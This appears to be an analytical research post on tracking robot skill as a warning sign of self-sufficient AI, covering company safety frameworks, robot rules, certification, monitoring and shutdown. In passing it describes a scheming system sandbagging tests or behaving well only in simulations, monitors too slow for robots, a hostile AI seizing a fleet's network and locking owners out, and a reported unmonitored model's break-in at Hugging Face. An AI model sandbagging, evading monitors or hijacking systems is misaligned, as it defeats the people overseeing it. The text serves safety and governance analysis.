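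Suppose the true figure today is 10 million. Automating 99 per cent of their work would leave 100,000 people, and automating 99.99 per cent would leave 1,000. A survey accurate to within one percentage point could not distinguish the two, yet Cotra worries most about the low thousands and below. In her newsletter, she expects an ambiguous period like this, with robots everywhere, people still doing odd tasks throughout the industry, and nobody sure how replaceable those people are.

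Cotra would count automation of any kind, but Lee puts more weight on humanoids, which he calls a "canary in the coal mine". He expects companies to find it cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts and fix it. They would automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people for the rest and expand. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

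Fast progress on one indicator can also make up for slow progress on another. Lee thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after engineers redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. So slow progress on hands wouldn't be very reassuring if the number of robots was rising fast.

That number is the easiest indicator to follow, because robot makers like to announce it. UBTECH plans to build one humanoid every ten minutes at its factory in Liuzhou, which would come to about 52,000 a year if the factory never stopped. Actual output may differ, but satellite pictures, shipping data and sales figures should make a fleet of that size difficult to hide.

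Outsiders cannot tell what robots can do by counting them, though. The 96 robots in the Chinese fleet experiment became much better at packing phones between morning and evening, but they looked the same. A developer can send an improvement like that to every robot overnight.

### What AI companies test for

A customer who pays for a robot usually knows how well it does its job but has little reason to tell anyone else. Leading AI companies already test their models for certain dangerous abilities and publish some of the results, so they could in principle do the same for physical skill.

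Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four thresholds that call for stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that people rely on heavily and that might sabotage their work, and one concerns automated research. The last threshold lists robotics, along with energy, weapons and AI itself, as fields where a model that could replace or greatly speed up a top research team might upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and able to bring on the other dangers quickly.

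Research on robots also takes a different ability from the manual skill the delay argument is about. A model's ability to design a better gripper would count towards the threshold if Anthropic tested for it, but a learned ability to change pump seals with an existing gripper would not.

The sabotage threshold comes closer. It applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government and other high-stakes places. A general model running the robots that maintained a power station could reasonably qualify. But it would qualify because of its access to the station, and it might have done most of its learning years earlier in a warehouse.

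OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It lists five further areas for research, including models that can copy themselves and gather resources, but none covers robotics or manual skill. It treats physical work as a warning sign only in biology, where a model reaches the top threshold if people can connect it to laboratory equipment and it can then complete the entire production of a biological threat without human help.

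OpenAI also says it tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and if a test exists that closely follows the potential for that harm. The last requirement would be the hardest for physical skill to meet, because a high score at turbine repair mostly indicates that a model can maintain turbines. A high score at making dangerous pathogens is alarming in itself, since hardly anyone has an innocent reason to want a model that can do that.

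Newer documents take a similar approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European rules and published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It ranks loss-of-control risks by how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people. Its examples include completing software projects and hiding flaws in them, but it has no separate measure of manual skill.

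OpenAI has since proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A robot fleet could learn to weld without changing a language model's perplexity, so one of the other tests would have to measure physical skill for the agreement to cover it.

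What companies choose to measure can also influence the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If companies leave physical skill out of their frameworks, legislators who copy their categories may omit it too.

### What robot rules ask about

Robots have had safety rules for much longer than language models. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main American, British and European rules as of August 2025. The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers dangers such as unsafe materials, missing emergency stops and people getting trapped inside a machine. Manufacturers must have their machines tested before selling them. International standards for industrial and service robots cover similar hazards.

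Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who announced a research group called Convergent Robotics on the Effective Altruism Forum, make the same complaint about robot rules in general. They argue that the rules treat safety as a mechanical matter, chiefly whether a robot will hit someone too hard. A robot that learned fifty new trades would comply with such a rule as long as it never bumped into anybody.

One clause in the Machinery Regulation goes further by forbidding a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and the regulation explicitly considers machines whose behavior changes as they learn. If a manufacturer had to define every task and amend the list whenever a robot learned a new one, inspectors would have a dated record of the robot's skills. This record would be much less useful for a robot that can pick up a job from a short explanation, since the list would either run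 to thousands of entries or be as vague as "general labour".

Other rules could supply parts of a reporting system, although legislators wrote them for different purposes:

- The United States requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude. A similar rule for mobile robots would make them easier to count.
- Chinese officials have announced rules on software updates for self-driving cars, because an update might hide a defect or introduce one. An update is also how a whole fleet gains a skill at once, so a notice that listed new abilities would tell regulators what the fleet had learned.
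- A proposed American programme for self-driving cars would have manufacturers describe how they trained the driving software and where they intend it to work.

European rules also require records of a robot's safety-related decisions. Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep the data for a year and the AI Act for at least six months, but a manufacturer could satisfy both by keeping the data for a year. A bigger limitation is that these records help investigators explain accidents, and a fleet can become very skilled without having an accident.

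### Proposals for certificates and tests

Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to certify robots before deployment. Each robot would have a model card that publicly summarizes its training data, safety test results, intended settings and the precautions its maker has taken. Governments could then confine the robot to those settings, require it to identify itself remotely and audit its manufacturer, with stricter treatment for riskier uses. They also call for recorders like those in aircraft, clearer rules on liability when an autonomous robot hurts someone, and support for workers who lose their jobs.

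These proposals respond to accidents, hacking, surveillance and unemployment, and don't draw on the delay argument. Even so, several years of model cards would give outsiders a better record of robot skill than press releases do. Perlo and colleagues also ask whether governments should allow robots to build other robots, but they leave the question open. It is the question most relevant to self-sufficient AI, and a factory such as UBTECH's already gives regulators a reason to answer it.

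Alt and colleagues put testing first. They plan to red-team the most advanced robot models, deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously in situations drawn from biosecurity, cybersecurity and manufacturing. They insist on real robots because they expect capable models to recognise a simulation and associate it with being tested. A robot that behaved well only in simulations would pass simulated tests and still be dangerous. But physical tests are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically stage many of the most dangerous situations. The group intends to work directly with robot companies so that they adopt its findings, and with standards bodies so that the results inform the rules.

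Neither proposal measures how much practice an AI would still need after a hostile move. To measure this, evaluators could give a system a job it had never done, such as replacing a bearing in a plant with no manuals and no supplier to call, and time how long it took to become reliable. Repeating the test every year with new jobs would show whether the delay was shrinking. The test would also distinguish between Cotra's two answers to Lee, because a good general learner would become reliable at new jobs sooner than a system that had only learned specific ones.

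A scheming system might do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists among its research areas. Hiding skill at a regular job would be harder, because the customer would complain and the developer would retrain or replace the model. Work records therefore give a minimum estimate of what a robot can do, but no customer would notice if it hid skills that nobody has yet paid for.

### Why intent may not show

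AI companies have put more effort into detecting bad intentions than into measuring manual skill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

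A robot learning to repair pumps for a customer does none of those things. If its model has no hostile aims, the detectors have nothing to find, even if the skill later serves a hostile purpose. A test of skill cannot solve this problem. If harmless and hostile systems are equally likely to pass a test of pump repair, a pass should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a system is to be hostile.

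Monitoring might also be too slow for robots. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and a robot arm can do a lot of damage in that time. Alt and colleagues point out that robots run on fast control loops, so monitors would have to be much more efficient to keep up. Most existing methods were also built for language, whereas a robot policy may output only motor commands.

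People also have to decide which systems to monitor. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A robot developer might make the same mistake if it never tested what its models could do outside their regular jobs.

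### A response window before the hostile move

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems need four years of ordinary work to learn how to maintain power stations. If they started after a hostile move, people would have up to four years to respond. People would lose that time if the systems finished learning before the move, but the four years of learning would still have happened in public. A government that had decided to impose conditions once robots could do half the work might have about two years to impose them, while one that waited for a hostile act would miss the whole period.

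During those four years, the only sign of danger might be that robots were getting good at their jobs. Early learning therefore gives an earlier chance to respond only to people who are prepared to treat capability as a reason to act.

Pessimists doubt that many outsiders would see growing fleets as a warning, because they would look like ordinary commercial success. Each year of success would also make the fleets harder to stop. According to Alt and colleagues, once machines do most of the work in a sector, companies redesign its buildings around them, as they already have in warehouses and ports. People then forget how to do the work, and eventually how to supervise it. Alt and colleagues compare the result to the trouble urban planners have in undoing decades of building for cars.

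Even an agreed shutdown could be slow, because people might have to visit thousands of warehouses, hospitals and homes to switch robots off or change their software. A permanent network connection would make this quicker, but attackers could also use it. A hostile AI that took over the connection would control the robots and could lock their owners out.

Optimists see more opportunities in the same slow build-up. Lee observes that Waymo has a working driverless car but still needs years to build factories and get regulatory approval. Perlo and colleagues add that limited batteries, processing power and range of movement give designers time to make robots safer. Every factory, permit, insurance policy and software update also gives somebody a chance to set a condition.

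The conditions could allow deployment to continue. A power company could run its station without robots for a week each year to keep a human crew in practice, which would slow the loss of skill that Alt and colleagues fear. Regulators could require each robot to have a switch that works without a network, or limit which companies may combine records from different customers. Measures like these are cheapest before the robots arrive. A company that still has a crew who know the station only needs to keep them in practice, but one that dismissed its crew ten years ago would have to train a new one.

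The optimistic view has two weak points. Perlo and colleagues expect that AI systems could shorten the time needed to design, test and build new hardware, so the build-up might speed up just when people most needed it to be slow. Cotra also notes that the AI supply chain is not a heavily regulated consumer business. If its firms were slow to automate, AI companies could take over the work themselves. A robot that cares for elderly people at home will attract inspectors, but one that moves wafers inside a private fab may never meet a member of the public. The most important skills for self-sufficient AI could therefore develop where outsiders have the fewest opportunities to intervene.

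### Acting on capability alone

In 2026, OpenAI slowed down partly because of what its own models could do. After preliminary evidence that its then-unreleased Astra model might have reached the top cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI tightened its security and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

OpenAI's pause is a weaker precedent for limiting maintenance robots than it looks. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened in the same period, so OpenAI was responding to an incident as well as a capability. It had written down the threshold more than a year earlier, so nobody had to argue from scratch about whether the capability was dangerous. It also paused work only on models that customers did not yet depend on. A government that wanted to limit maintenance robots would probably have no incident to point to and no agreed threshold,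 and the owners of thousands of factories would object.

Competition makes this harder. Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a careful developer that paused alone might let the least careful ones set the pace. A robot maker that refused to teach its machines to repair power stations would face the same problem. So would a country that banned such robots while its rivals built them, unless the rivals agreed to similar limits and each side could check that the other kept to them.

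Those who would act anyway can cite nuclear inspections as a precedent, though an imperfect one. Governments accepted controls on civilian reactors even in countries that had shown no sign of wanting a bomb, because the technology was dangerous enough in the wrong hands. But inspectors could concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which have few uses outside reactors and weapons. Robots have no equivalent material, and a rule covering every machine able to change a bearing would cover a large part of industry.

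A narrower rule could require permission from regulators before anyone combined certain abilities in one system, while leaving ordinary repair robots alone. A robot that changes bearings is not very dangerous by itself, and neither is a language model that plans maintenance schedules. A single system that can plan, repair its own power supply and build more robots comes much closer to what Cotra means by self-sufficiency, and few customers would need one that does all three. Regulators would have to inspect software connections and contracts as well as machines, because a fleet can look the same after somebody puts a general model in charge of it.
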